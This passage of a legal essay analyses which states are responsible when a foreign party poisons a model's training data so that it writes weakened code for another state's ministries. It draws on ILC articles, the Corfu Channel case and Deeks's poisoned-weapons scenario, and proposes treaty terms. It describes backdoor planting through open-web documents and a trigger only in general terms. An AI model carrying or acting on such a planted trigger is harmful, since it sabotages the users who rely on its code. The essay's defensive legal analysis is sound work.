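State B may come to believe State A's account that an outsider planted the backdoor and that nobody in A knew about it when A signed the certificate. B must still find and replace the weakened code in its ministries, and it may want A to answer for the damage. Even if A was deceived, it may still be legally responsible, depending on what it had promised and what its officials did or failed to do.

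### Conduct and breach

Lawyers usually start from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles with commentaries by a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but many states accept most of them as customary law, which binds states without their signing anything. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or failure to act that is attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

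Under the articles, A is not responsible for B's losses, however large, unless A broke an obligation. A state can breach some obligations without harming another state. If A had agreed to run certain tests and did not, it would be in breach even if the model turned out to be clean.

The Commission accepts that a state's unilateral act can create an obligation without a treaty, so B could argue that A was bound by the certificate alone. A would presumably reply that it had only reported what it believed.

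### When a private company built the model

The company in State A is an ordinary private firm, and a state is not responsible for everything its companies do. Austria lists the exceptions in a statement in CCDCOE's *State responsibility*, a collection of national positions. A state is responsible for a body that exercises governmental authority, for private actors who follow its instructions or act under its direction or effective control, and for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. Ownership is not among these exceptions, so A is not responsible for the company's failure to find the backdoor, let alone for what X did.

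B would do better to focus on A's officials. A ministry reviewed the tests and signed the certificate, and those are acts of the state. If the officials never asked whether the company had tested the model on work for B's ministries, that omission is the state's too. B might also argue that A adopted the company's conduct by certifying its model, but vouching for a product falls short of claiming it as one's own work.

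The Commission treats a state as a single legal person, even if its domestic law divides it into separate bodies. If A's intelligence service knew about X's campaign, A's plea that the ministry did not know would probably fail.

Attribution is simpler when A's armed forces use the model themselves. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* traces the state's responsibility to the commander who authorises a weapon's use. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022) traces it further back, to the officials who decide to adopt a system, because an operator may have no real influence over what the system does. On this view, a state that buys AI from a company must check that the system complies with the state's obligations, and it remains responsible if it chooses not to check.

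### How careful A had to be

The Commission's articles contain no general rule about fault. A state breaches some obligations, such as the prohibition of genocide, only if it acts with a particular intention, while for others its intentions and knowledge are irrelevant. Whether fault matters therefore depends on the obligation, and A and B can largely settle the question when they draft their treaty.

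One of three standards is most likely to apply. Under strict responsibility, A is in breach if the certificate is false, however careful A was. Under objective reasonableness, A is in breach if a reasonable state could not have believed what A believed, given the information available at the time. Under due diligence, A must take the care that can reasonably be expected, and this duty may continue after A has signed.

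The table applies them to a certificate stating that the model has no backdoor. In each case, X has poisoned the model and the certificate is false.

| Standard | A made every reasonable search | A skipped an easy test for work done for B | A searched well, then ignored a new detection tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict responsibility | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Objective reasonableness at signing | Probably not responsible | Responsible | Probably not responsible |
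| Continuing due diligence | Not responsible | Responsible | Probably responsible |

In the last column, two standards that usually give the same answer can give different ones. If the test is what A reasonably believed at signing, a tool that appeared later, such as the Microsoft researchers' scanner, would be irrelevant, but a continuing duty of care might require the company to run it.

The "probably not" entries under objective reasonableness depend on how confident A claimed to be. No search can rule out a backdoor, so B could argue that A was unreasonable to certify that the model had none, however well the company had searched.

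### Deeks's poisoned underwater vehicles

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, has analysed a similar case involving weapons. She labels the states differently from the running case. State A, the owner, builds a fleet of armed autonomous underwater vehicles for self-defence. State B, the poisoner, tampers with their training data so that they will detect threats where there are none. The poisoner knows that the vehicles may fire at harmless objects, though it does not necessarily want them to. The vehicles mistake a 1,000-passenger cruise ship from neighbouring State C, the victim, for a warship about to attack, and launch missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre on the victim's territory.

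Deeks tentatively concludes that a state which uses force by mistake does not break the law if it acted in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. She admits there is little evidence for this. The main precedent is from 1988, when the United States shot down an Iranian airliner, mistakenly believing it was acting in self-defence. The United States suggested that such an error might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree.

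Whether the owner met this standard depends on how well it tested and secured the vehicles, and whether they could disable themselves after interference. If the poisoning came before the owner's weapons review, Deeks thinks the owner is probably responsible, assuming that a reasonable state would have had security measures to prevent it and tests that would have revealed its effects. If the poisoner hacked the vehicles after the review, the owner can argue that it deployed a system that had passed proper tests. It might also plead force majeure, an excuse for events beyond a state's control. Deeks doesn't think coercion applies, because the poisoner has hijacked the owner's weapons rather than forced the owner to do something.

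The victim may be tempted to strike back, but if it believes the owner's explanation, it should conclude that force is unnecessary. The owner must therefore contact the victim immediately, and may have to share forensic evidence. Deeks thinks the case that the poisoner caused an unlawful use of force against the victim is stronger if the poisoner could foresee the missile launches. Otherwise, its wrong seems to be unlawful intervention against the owner. She adds that the poisoner arguably broke the laws of war by doing nothing to make sure that the sabotaged vehicles would spare civilians.

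In the running case, X's documents entered the model in pretraining, before anyone tested it, which is worse for A under Deeks's distinction. But her conclusion assumes that proper tests would have revealed the poisoning. The timing matters only because an earlier attack gives the reviewers a chance to catch it, and their chance of doing so depends on whether A's company could have guessed the trigger.

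Because mistakes with such weapons are so serious, Deeks also wants states to demand very high confidence in a system's performance, hire friendly hackers to attack it and test it against a hostile AI system before deploying it. If states think this is more than reasonableness requires, she proposes a higher standard, which she calls "abundance of caution". Under that standard, the state that owned the system would probably be responsible unless its cybersecurity was excellent and a reasonable state would not have foreseen that anyone had the skill to interfere.

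This standard would need some adjustment for X, because friendly hackers look for ways to break in and X never broke in. The nearest equivalent is the poisoning exercise that Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

### Force majeure

Article 23 of the Commission's articles, on force majeure, excuses a breach if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, made it materially impossible to perform the obligation. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation, or if the state had assumed the risk of it. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, argues that force majeure should not protect states from responsibility for the mistakes of autonomous weapons. State A has a somewhat better case than those states, since it fired nothing and a third party interfered with the model.

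A would now find it hard to call the poisoning of its model unforeseen, though ten years ago it perhaps could have. Souly, Hu and their colleagues ran their experiments in 2025 and 2026, and the European Union's AI Act now mentions data poisoning by name. A can truthfully say that it did not foresee X's particular documents, but it could have foreseen the general risk. Deeks takes a similar view of accidental clashes between two states' autonomous vehicles, which might have been force majeure in 2015 but which she now considers "eminently foreseeable".

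Events around the Baltic in 2026 show how quickly a state can lose this part of the excuse. Stray Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic states early in the year. In May, two more damaged oil tanks in Latvia, according to *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026). Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said Russian electronic warfare had diverted them from targets in Russia. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) describes at least four more straying into Baltic airspace in November. On Ukraine's account, this matches Deeks's scenario, except that the interference happened in flight instead of in training. Ukraine could hardly call the later incidents unforeseen, though it might still be unable to stop Russia from causing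 them.

A could make the same reply. A foreseeable risk may still be unavoidable, and Article 23 covers an irresistible force as well as an unforeseen event, so a hurricane can qualify even though hurricanes are expected. A could add that no existing method reliably finds a backdoor like X's, so knowing about the danger in general did not help A find this one.

This is a good reply about the poisoning, but A also has to show that it could not avoid the *breach*. Nobody forced A to certify that the model had no backdoor, and it could have described only the company's searches. A would have a stronger case if it had already promised to supply a clean model, because it could then argue that performance had become impossible. Even so, the company could have trained on a smaller set of carefully vetted text. That would have been expensive and might have produced a worse model, but Albader notes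 that difficulty does not count as impossibility.

X's conduct was certainly beyond A's control, and perhaps the private company's decisions about training data were too, but A did control its own review. Albader recalls that in 1906 French officers at gunnery practice accidentally killed an American on a passing ship, and France had to pay because it had been negligent. By contrast, bombs that fall from a military aircraft in distress may be force majeure if the state could not have avoided the emergency. If A's reviewers skipped an obvious test, its case is closer to the French one.

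**Risk not assumed.** A state that knows about data poisoning and still gives an unconditional guarantee has arguably accepted the risk that the guarantee is false. A certificate that lists the searches and what they could have missed leaves most of that risk with B.

These conditions make force majeure of very little use to A. If the treaty requires only reasonable care and A was careful, it has not breached the treaty and needs no excuse. If A was careless, it contributed to its own breach. Force majeure would matter only if A had made a strict promise, and B can then argue that A accepted the risk by making it.

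### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The International Court of Justice has held a state responsible for a hidden danger without finding out who put it there. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain, which counted 44 people killed and 42 injured, sued Albania, and the court held Albania responsible in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949).

Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines, but offered almost no evidence for this. It mainly argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified to seeing mines loaded onto the ships, but the court wanted more certainty for such a serious charge. It concluded that the minelayers were unknown.

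Britain's remaining argument was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The court held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew, make it responsible or shift the burden of proof. But because a victim often cannot gather evidence on another state's territory, the court allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt.

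A good deal of evidence suggested that Albania knew about the mines. It had kept a close watch on the channel and had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours, within about 500 metres of the coast. Court-appointed experts sent a blacked-out boat past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and observers there could see and hear it. Albania's later behaviour also counted against it. When British minesweepers found the minefield, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not about the mines, and it held no investigation.

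The court decided that Albania must have known about the minefield, and should have told shipping about it and warned the approaching warships. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania had time to warn the ships, because its lookouts reported them almost two hours before the first explosion. The court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, according to its summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949).

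### What B could infer about A's knowledge

The judgment does not make A responsible for every backdoor that its company failed to notice. The court found that Albania knew, even though nobody could produce a document or witness to prove it. B would likewise have to show that A knew about the backdoor and kept quiet, and the company's failure to notice it would not show that.

B could adapt the boat experiment by giving independent experts the model and the tools that A's company had when A signed, without telling them the trigger. A's claim of ignorance would look doubtful if most of them found the backdoor within a day, while the experiment would support A if none did. The test would be a little unfair to A, because the experts would know that a backdoor existed and would search harder, just as the observers in 1949 knew to look for a boat.

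Even a quick discovery would not prove much unless the company had run the tests. A company that never ran the right test might have seen nothing, unlike Albania's lookouts, who were at their posts. B's case would be far stronger if the company's logs contained a suspicious result that someone had marked as harmless.

A's behaviour after a discovery would also be evidence of what it knew. An innocent government that learns of an outsider's tampering would normally investigate and complain. If A quietly replaced the model, or objected to B's inspectors without mentioning the backdoor, B could reasonably suspect that A had known for some time.

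### The duty to warn

Albania's duty to warn did not depend on who had laid the mines. By the same reasoning, A should not wait to trace the backdoor to X before warning B. Force majeure would not excuse a delay either, because it applies only while the circumstances that caused it last, and nothing prevents A from sending a warning once it knows about the backdoor.

The case does not fit a poisoned model perfectly. The court based the duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" and the freedom of shipping, and weakened code may not endanger anyone's life. The court also relied on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Norway applies a similar idea to cyber operations in its statement in the CCDCOE collection, saying that a state may be responsible if it knows of a seriously harmful operation from its territory and fails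 to take reasonably available measures to stop it. This would help B if the model ran on servers in A. If B had downloaded the weights and ran them in its own data centre, A could say that nobody was using its territory. B would therefore be safer if the treaty included an express duty to notify.

A public warning that included the trigger would also let anybody use it against people still running the model. A warning about mines doesn't carry this danger, because ships can steer around a minefield once they know where it is. A could tell B and other known users privately, give them a short time to stop using the model, and only then make a public announcement. The trigger could stay secret for longer, although B's experts would need it to check which code was affected.

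Delay does not automatically make A responsible for all the damage. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened anyway, from legal causation, which asks whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Suppose B uses the model for 300 days, and A discovers the backdoor on day 270 but says nothing until day 300. A's silence did not cause the weaknesses in code from the first 270 days, but it caused B to keep collecting bad code for another month and may have given attackers another month to exploit the older code.

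### Should A be strictly responsible?

Strict responsibility is attractive because B would not have to prove what A knew or how carefully it searched, and A holds most of that evidence. It would also stop A from using poisoning as an excuse, which a guilty A could fabricate by posting the poisoned documents itself. A would have broken its promise whether A or X planted the backdoor, so B could claim for the breach without proving who did it.

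The rule would also give states a reason to take more care than the usual minimum. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a backdoor that would cost B $500 million, an expected loss of $10 million. A search beyond the usual checks would cost $3 million and halve that expected loss. If A must pay for any damage, the search is worth buying because it cuts A's expected compensation by $5 million. Under a reasonableness standard, A might skip the search because no other state does it.

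Several writers have proposed strict rules for related problems. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) suggests a strict rule for mistaken self-defence, after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* raises the possibility of one for military AI, by analogy with other lawful but hazardous activities, but accepts that states would have to adopt new rules, which they have not done.

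The main objection to strict responsibility is that A is also a victim. X sabotaged the product of A's company, and A would have to pay for the damage X caused. This would make sabotage even more attractive, because for the cost of some web pages X could weaken B's software, leave A owing enormous compensation and start a dispute between them. If A has committed a wrongful act, B may also be entitled to take countermeasures, which A might regard as an outrageous response to something it did not do.

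There are also practical objections to making A pay for every flaw the backdoor caused. B would have less reason to do its own checks of the code. A might refuse to certify anything, leaving B with no information about the model. Most seriously, if A found the backdoor after signing, it might keep quiet because it would owe full compensation as soon as it disclosed the problem.

A treaty could keep much of the benefit without treating an innocent A as a wrongdoer. According to the Commission's commentary, states may owe compensation for the consequences of lawful conduct. A could agree to pay for certain losses whenever a listed backdoor was found, whoever had planted it. A would break the treaty only if it refused to pay, so the backdoor alone would not entitle B to take countermeasures. The treaty could also cap the payment and reduce it if A reported the backdoor within, say, three days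 of finding it, so that A would pay less by reporting quickly than by staying silent and being found out.

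## What the planting state answers for, and how blame is shared

Party X wrote the documents that weakened State B's code, so B will want X to answer for the damage, regardless of what State A owes. If X is a state, B must show that X broke an obligation by planting the behaviour, which is hard under existing law. Much of the legal argument concerns states that break into computers, whereas X only published web pages.

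If X is a private group, the rules that keep A from answering for its company's conduct would usually protect X's home state too. From here on, X is a state.

### Three views of sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, and states disagree about how far it protects the computers there. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) sorts their positions into three camps.

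France and the African Union, which has 55 member states, hold that a state breaks the law whenever it enters computer systems in another state without permission, even if it does no damage. Most Western states hold that the entry must also have a harmful effect. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, likewise requires physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with work that only governments do. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. It relies on the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other may decide for itself. Kurosaki groups the United States with Britain, although the US government has avoided taking a clear position.

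| View | X breaks into the company's data store | X posts text on the open web |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access is enough (France, African Union) | Unlawful as soon as X gets in | Probably no violation, because X entered nothing without permission |
| A harmful effect is necessary (*Tallinn Manual*) | Unlawful once somebody can prove the effect | The same |
| Sovereignty is not a separate rule (Britain) | Unlawful only if X coerces another state | The same |

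Kurosaki thinks the French and African view suits data poisoning best, because a state can object at the moment of intrusion instead of waiting for harm. But the company's crawler came to X's page and copied it, so X didn't intrude on anything. To show that poisoning is practical, Kurosaki cites the $60 attack with expired domains that Carlini and colleagues described. Anyone may buy such a domain, so the rule Kurosaki favours might not cover this attack.

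If X hacked someone's website to post its text, that would be unauthorised access, but the wrong would be to the state where the website's server stands, which may be neither A nor B. Even a break-in at the company's data store would wrong A rather than B. B has its own claim only if there is a harmful effect on its territory or a treaty gives it one.

The *Tallinn Manual* approach may therefore help B more, because how X caused the effect matters less under it. If B's tax office has to shut down its systems to replace the weakened code, B can point to a loss of functionality and to interference with government work. Kurosaki objects that nobody can demonstrate the damage until the backdoor activates, perhaps years later, and that the path from the poisoning to the harm is hard to trace. The first objection is weaker once investigators know the trigger, because they can then demonstrate the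 fault on the model itself. It is much stronger if A catches X inside the data store before training begins, because there is then no effect to point to.

On the British view, B has almost no case, because officials in A and B remain free to choose their policies, even though they rely on false information. B would have a stronger case if X revealed the backdoor and threatened to use it unless B dropped a trade dispute, because that would be coercion.

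The best objection to the French and African view is that it would make most spying by computer unlawful, while states have traditionally held that international law does not forbid spying. After hackers copied the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office in 2015, a former head of the CIA and the NSA called it "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki replies that the African Union and Austria are now eroding this tradition, and that a state which breaks a rule while denying the deed leaves the rule intact. This reply works for states that deny what they did, but less well for Britain and the United States, which have kept their legal positions open so that their agencies can keep entering foreign networks.

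That choice now limits how they can respond to poisoning, which is the paradox in Kurosaki's title. In April 2023 Britain hosted a trial in which British, American and Australian drones shared data while their operators retrained the AI models in flight. If an enemy had poisoned those models, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling the intrusion a violation of its sovereignty, and so none for countermeasures. It could still have responded with lawful but unfriendly acts, such as expelling diplomats. It could also have pleaded necessity, but that requires a grave and imminent danger, which is hard to show for a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

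### Sabotage in peacetime

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, reach a conclusion that X would welcome. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), they ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They think such an operation is unlikely to count as a use of force, so the victim could not respond in self-defence. It might be unlawful intervention, depending on whether the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of some protected right. But they know of no rule against cyber sabotage as such, just as there is none against espionage, and they believe that a carefully designed operation could stay within the law. (Unlike Conti, they say that they are not advocating one.)

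Corn and Jensen's summary does not discuss whether sovereignty is a rule in itself, the main point in dispute between Kurosaki's camps. A state that accepts the *Tallinn Manual* view could agree with everything they say about force and intervention and still call the operation unlawful because of its effects. The comparison with espionage is also weaker for a backdoor, because a spy copies information and leaves the system working as before. Finally, Corn and Jensen have "precision tools" in mind, and text on the open web is not a precision tool.

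Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, is more worried about timing. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), he argues that states will mostly poison data before a war, while the law of armed conflict applies only once a war has begun. If a poisoned system later kills civilians, that law covers how its owner used it, but not the earlier poisoning.

White would fill the gap with the Martens Clause, a provision in the treaties on war under which principles of humanity still protect people in cases the treaties do not cover. Applying it to poisoning would mean asking whether the planter could foresee the harm, how essential the affected systems are and whether anyone can undo the damage. White concedes that most lawyers think the clause, too, belongs to the law of armed conflict and has no force before a conflict starts. Even if they are wrong, the clause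 provides no detailed rules. B could use it to condemn X for endangering hospitals, but would struggle to get compensation for insecure code in a tax office.

### When the poisoner takes over the attacker's duties

In war, a force that attacks must check that its target is military, weigh the likely harm to civilians and take precautions to reduce it. If an enemy has tampered with the AI that selects the targets, it is unclear which side has these duties. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) argues that they pass to the tamperer when it could reasonably foresee the violence, because even a careful owner may be unable to notice the tampering in time.

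By this test, ordinary poisoning often leaves the duties with the owner. Suppose an enemy poisons a weapon to make it more aggressive, but the owner will not use it until next month and has not decided where. Kwik considers any harm to civilians too uncertain for the enemy to foresee. Backdoors are most likely to transfer the duties, since whoever holds the trigger can choose when and where the system fails.

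Other experts would be slower to shift responsibility to the tamperer. The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 guide to the law of armed conflict, does so only if the tamperer chooses the targets, or intends violence against civilians or indiscriminate violence. If the tamperer merely foresees that the weapon will fire indiscriminately, the weapon's owner keeps the attacker's duties. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, compares some tampering to a fencer's parry, which turns a blow aside without choosing where it lands. This is the best objection to Kwik, because a soldier who misdirects an incoming missile to save a convoy may have no time to work out what else it could hit. The objection is weaker when the tamperer had months to plan, as X did.

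X's trigger only partly fits Kwik's scheme. X cannot choose when the backdoor activates, because it responds whenever B's staff or contractors mention government work. But X did choose the victim and the kind of harm, so it could hardly call the result unforeseeable. Kwik's argument applies only to violence in armed conflict, and weak code is not violence in itself, so B could use the argument only as an analogy. Deeks similarly relies on foreseeability when she asks what the poisoner of the underwater vehicles did wrong.

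Kwik leaves some responsibility with the owner. An owner that recklessly accepts unsafe training data is more likely to have broken its own duties than one that took every reasonable step but faced a very sophisticated enemy. The same distinction matters in peacetime, when B must decide how much to claim from A and how much from X.

### One loss and two wrongdoers

Suppose A skipped the easy test for work done for B, X's planting was also unlawful, and B spends $40 million finding and replacing the weakened code. Article 47 of the International Law Commission's articles applies when several states are responsible for the *same* wrongful act. The injured state may hold each of them responsible but may not collect more than it lost, and the article does not decide what claims the responsible states have against each other.

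X planted the behaviour and A failed to look for it. These are different acts, so strictly speaking Article 47 does not apply. The Commission's commentary compares such cases to several states separately polluting one river, where each state's responsibility depends on its own conduct and obligations.

The commentary gives little support for letting A pay only a share of the $40 million on this basis, because international tribunals do not generally reduce what one wrongdoer owes when somebody else also contributed to the harm. In the Corfu Channel case, the court awarded Britain its full claim against Albania, £843,947, although it had not found that Albania laid the mines. A would owe less if it could separate out a part of the loss that its carelessness did not cause, or if B had contributed to the loss. B also could not recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided, for example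 by stopping use of the model when A warned it.

A's carelessness must also have made a difference. If the skipped test would have exposed the backdoor, B would never have used the model, and A owes the whole $40 million. If the test would have missed it, A still broke its promise, but B would have suffered the same loss. Courts usually have to guess what would have happened, but here experts can run the skipped test on the exact model file that A certified and see whether it finds the backdoor.

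The Commission's articles do not settle whether A, having paid B, can recover the money from X. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2019) proposes that when states commit separate wrongful acts that cause one indivisible injury, each would owe full reparation unless its contribution was negligible, and a state that had paid in full could claim against the others. Because the principles define contribution by causation, not guilt, A could hardly call its contribution negligible beside X's malice when the test it omitted would have prevented the whole loss.

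The principles are a proposal by scholars and in places go beyond existing law. The journal version of the *Guiding Principles* says that existing rules hardly capture such cases. A reply, *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020), objects that the principles complicate matters further, but it focuses on several states committing a single wrongful act, which is not the situation of A and X.

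### Four versions of the case

The table assumes that A promised B reasonable care, that X planted the backdoor unlawfully, that X owed B an obligation, and that any test A carelessly skipped would have found the backdoor.

| | Investigators identify X | X remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A was careful | X owes B $40 million; A owes no compensation | B has nobody to claim from |
| A was careless | A and X each owe B up to $40 million, but B may collect only $40 million in total | A owes B $40 million |

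If A was careful and investigators identify X as the state responsible, X owes B all of the compensation. If X refuses to pay, B may take countermeasures against X, but not against A. X may also owe A compensation, because A's company has to retrain its model. In practice, B will have difficulty collecting, since a state that secretly sabotaged B's ministries is unlikely to pay.

If A was careful and X remains unknown, B bears the loss. A must still keep any promise to warn B and repair the model, but it has no financial reason to help find X, and opening the company's records would be expensive and embarrassing. The treaty should therefore require A to help even when A has done nothing wrong.

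If A was careless and investigators identify X, B will probably seek compensation from A first, because A has signed a treaty with B and a skipped test is much easier to prove than a secret operation. If X later paid $25 million, B could collect no more than $15 million from A. If A had already paid everything, it would have to seek reimbursement from X, with no settled right to it.

A fares worst when it was careless and X stays hidden, because it then pays for damage that somebody else inflicted on purpose. Albania was in much the same position in 1949. But the alternative is to leave B, which did nothing wrong, to bear the loss. Making A pay would also give it a strong reason to look for X, and might make it more willing to open its records.

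### Terms to agree beforehand

A treaty could remove much of this uncertainty, starting with a ban on poisoning any model the agreement covers. It could forbid a state to place material anywhere, or pay others to do so, intending that a developer will train on it and so give a covered model a hidden behaviour. Requiring this intention would exclude ordinary propaganda and spam. The ban should apply even without unauthorised access, since X could otherwise comply and still post its documents. The treaty should also exempt tests the developer has agreed to, including the poisoning exercises that Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

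Such a ban would bind only the states that joined. If A and B signed it and X did not, B would still have to rely on the arguments about sovereignty. Some governments might stay out to keep the option of poisoning a rival's models, much as Britain and the United States have kept their freedom to enter foreign networks.

States could also promise to disclose what they have already planted. A useful declaration would include copies of the documents, the dates and addresses at which the state posted them, the intended trigger and the behaviour it was meant to produce. Developers could then search their training data for those documents and test their models with the trigger. The declaration would have to cover attempts that may have failed and, like A's warning to B, should be made in confidence.

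Nobody could check that a declaration was complete. But the duty to declare would still help B if investigators later traced an undeclared planting to X, because X would have broken a clear promise even if lawyers disagreed about sovereignty.

X might be more willing to disclose if the treaty offered an amnesty, such as protection from countermeasures and a lower payment for any planting it reported within 30 days. But X has little to fear if it does not expect to be caught. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that investigators will trace the backdoor and make it pay $40 million, silence has an expected cost of $2 million, so X would save money by confessing only if confession cost less than that. If better tracing raised the chance to 50%, X would have reason to accept a settlement of up to $20 million.

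States might plant backdoors, use them for a while and confess when discovery seemed close. The treaty could reduce this risk by limiting the amnesty to material planted before the treaty took effect, and by denying amnesty to a state that investigators already suspected.

The convention on damage caused by space objects offers a model for sharing costs. When two states' objects collide and harm a third state, and both are liable, the third state may claim the full amount from either. The two liable states then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if their shares of fault can't be established. Under a similar rule, B could collect from A at once, and A would have a definite right to recover most of the money from X.

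### The weapons Japan left in China

States have already agreed who pays for one kind of hidden danger that a foreign government leaves behind. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemical weapons that a state abandoned on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without that state's consent. Under the part of its verification annex called *Old Chemical Weapons and Abandoned Chemical Weapons*, the abandoning state must declare what it knows about the weapons' location, type and quantity within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it. If necessary, the convention's inspectors establish where the weapons came from and who left them. The abandoning state must then provide all the money, expertise and equipment needed to destroy them, and the state where they lie must cooperate.

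The largest test of these rules concerns the weapons Japan left in China during the Second World War. The two governments signed memorandums on destroying them in 1999 and 2012, according to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Japan (2026) told the organisation that oversees the convention that it had declared 183,133 items by the end of February 2026 and destroyed 149,378 of them, about 82% of those declared so far.

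China (2026) complained to the same organisation that Japan had already missed the deadline four times. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the current plan requires Japan to finish work at Haerbaling, one of the burial sites, by the end of 2027 for weapons declared before 2023. In November 2026, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported the Chinese delegation's warning that Japan might miss this deadline too, and that Japan had cut the budget for the work by 22% since 2025. China also says Japan has not given full information about where the weapons are. Japan says it has made continuous efforts.

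These complaints come from one side, but the missed deadlines show that a rule about who pays leaves much unsettled. Japan clearly has to pay, but it also controls the budget, so China has to wait. A treaty on poisoned models should therefore require the planting state to pay B a fixed sum by a fixed date, so that B can replace its code itself.

The bigger difference is that everybody knows who left the weapons in China, whereas X has hidden its authorship. A buried shell is also in one place, and destroying it ends the danger. X's text may be in several archives and many developers' models, so the treaty would have to require X to pay for repairs in A as well as B, and perhaps in countries X never meant to harm.

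The convention provides for weapons whose owner nobody can identify. The state where they lie may ask the organisation and other members for help, but none of them has to give it. That may be enough for an occasional unexplained shell. With poisoned models, an unknown culprit could be the usual case, and B would need more dependable help, such as a fund to which every member contributes in advance. The fund could pay B promptly and take over B's claim. If investigators ever identified X as the culprit, X would then owe the money to the fund.
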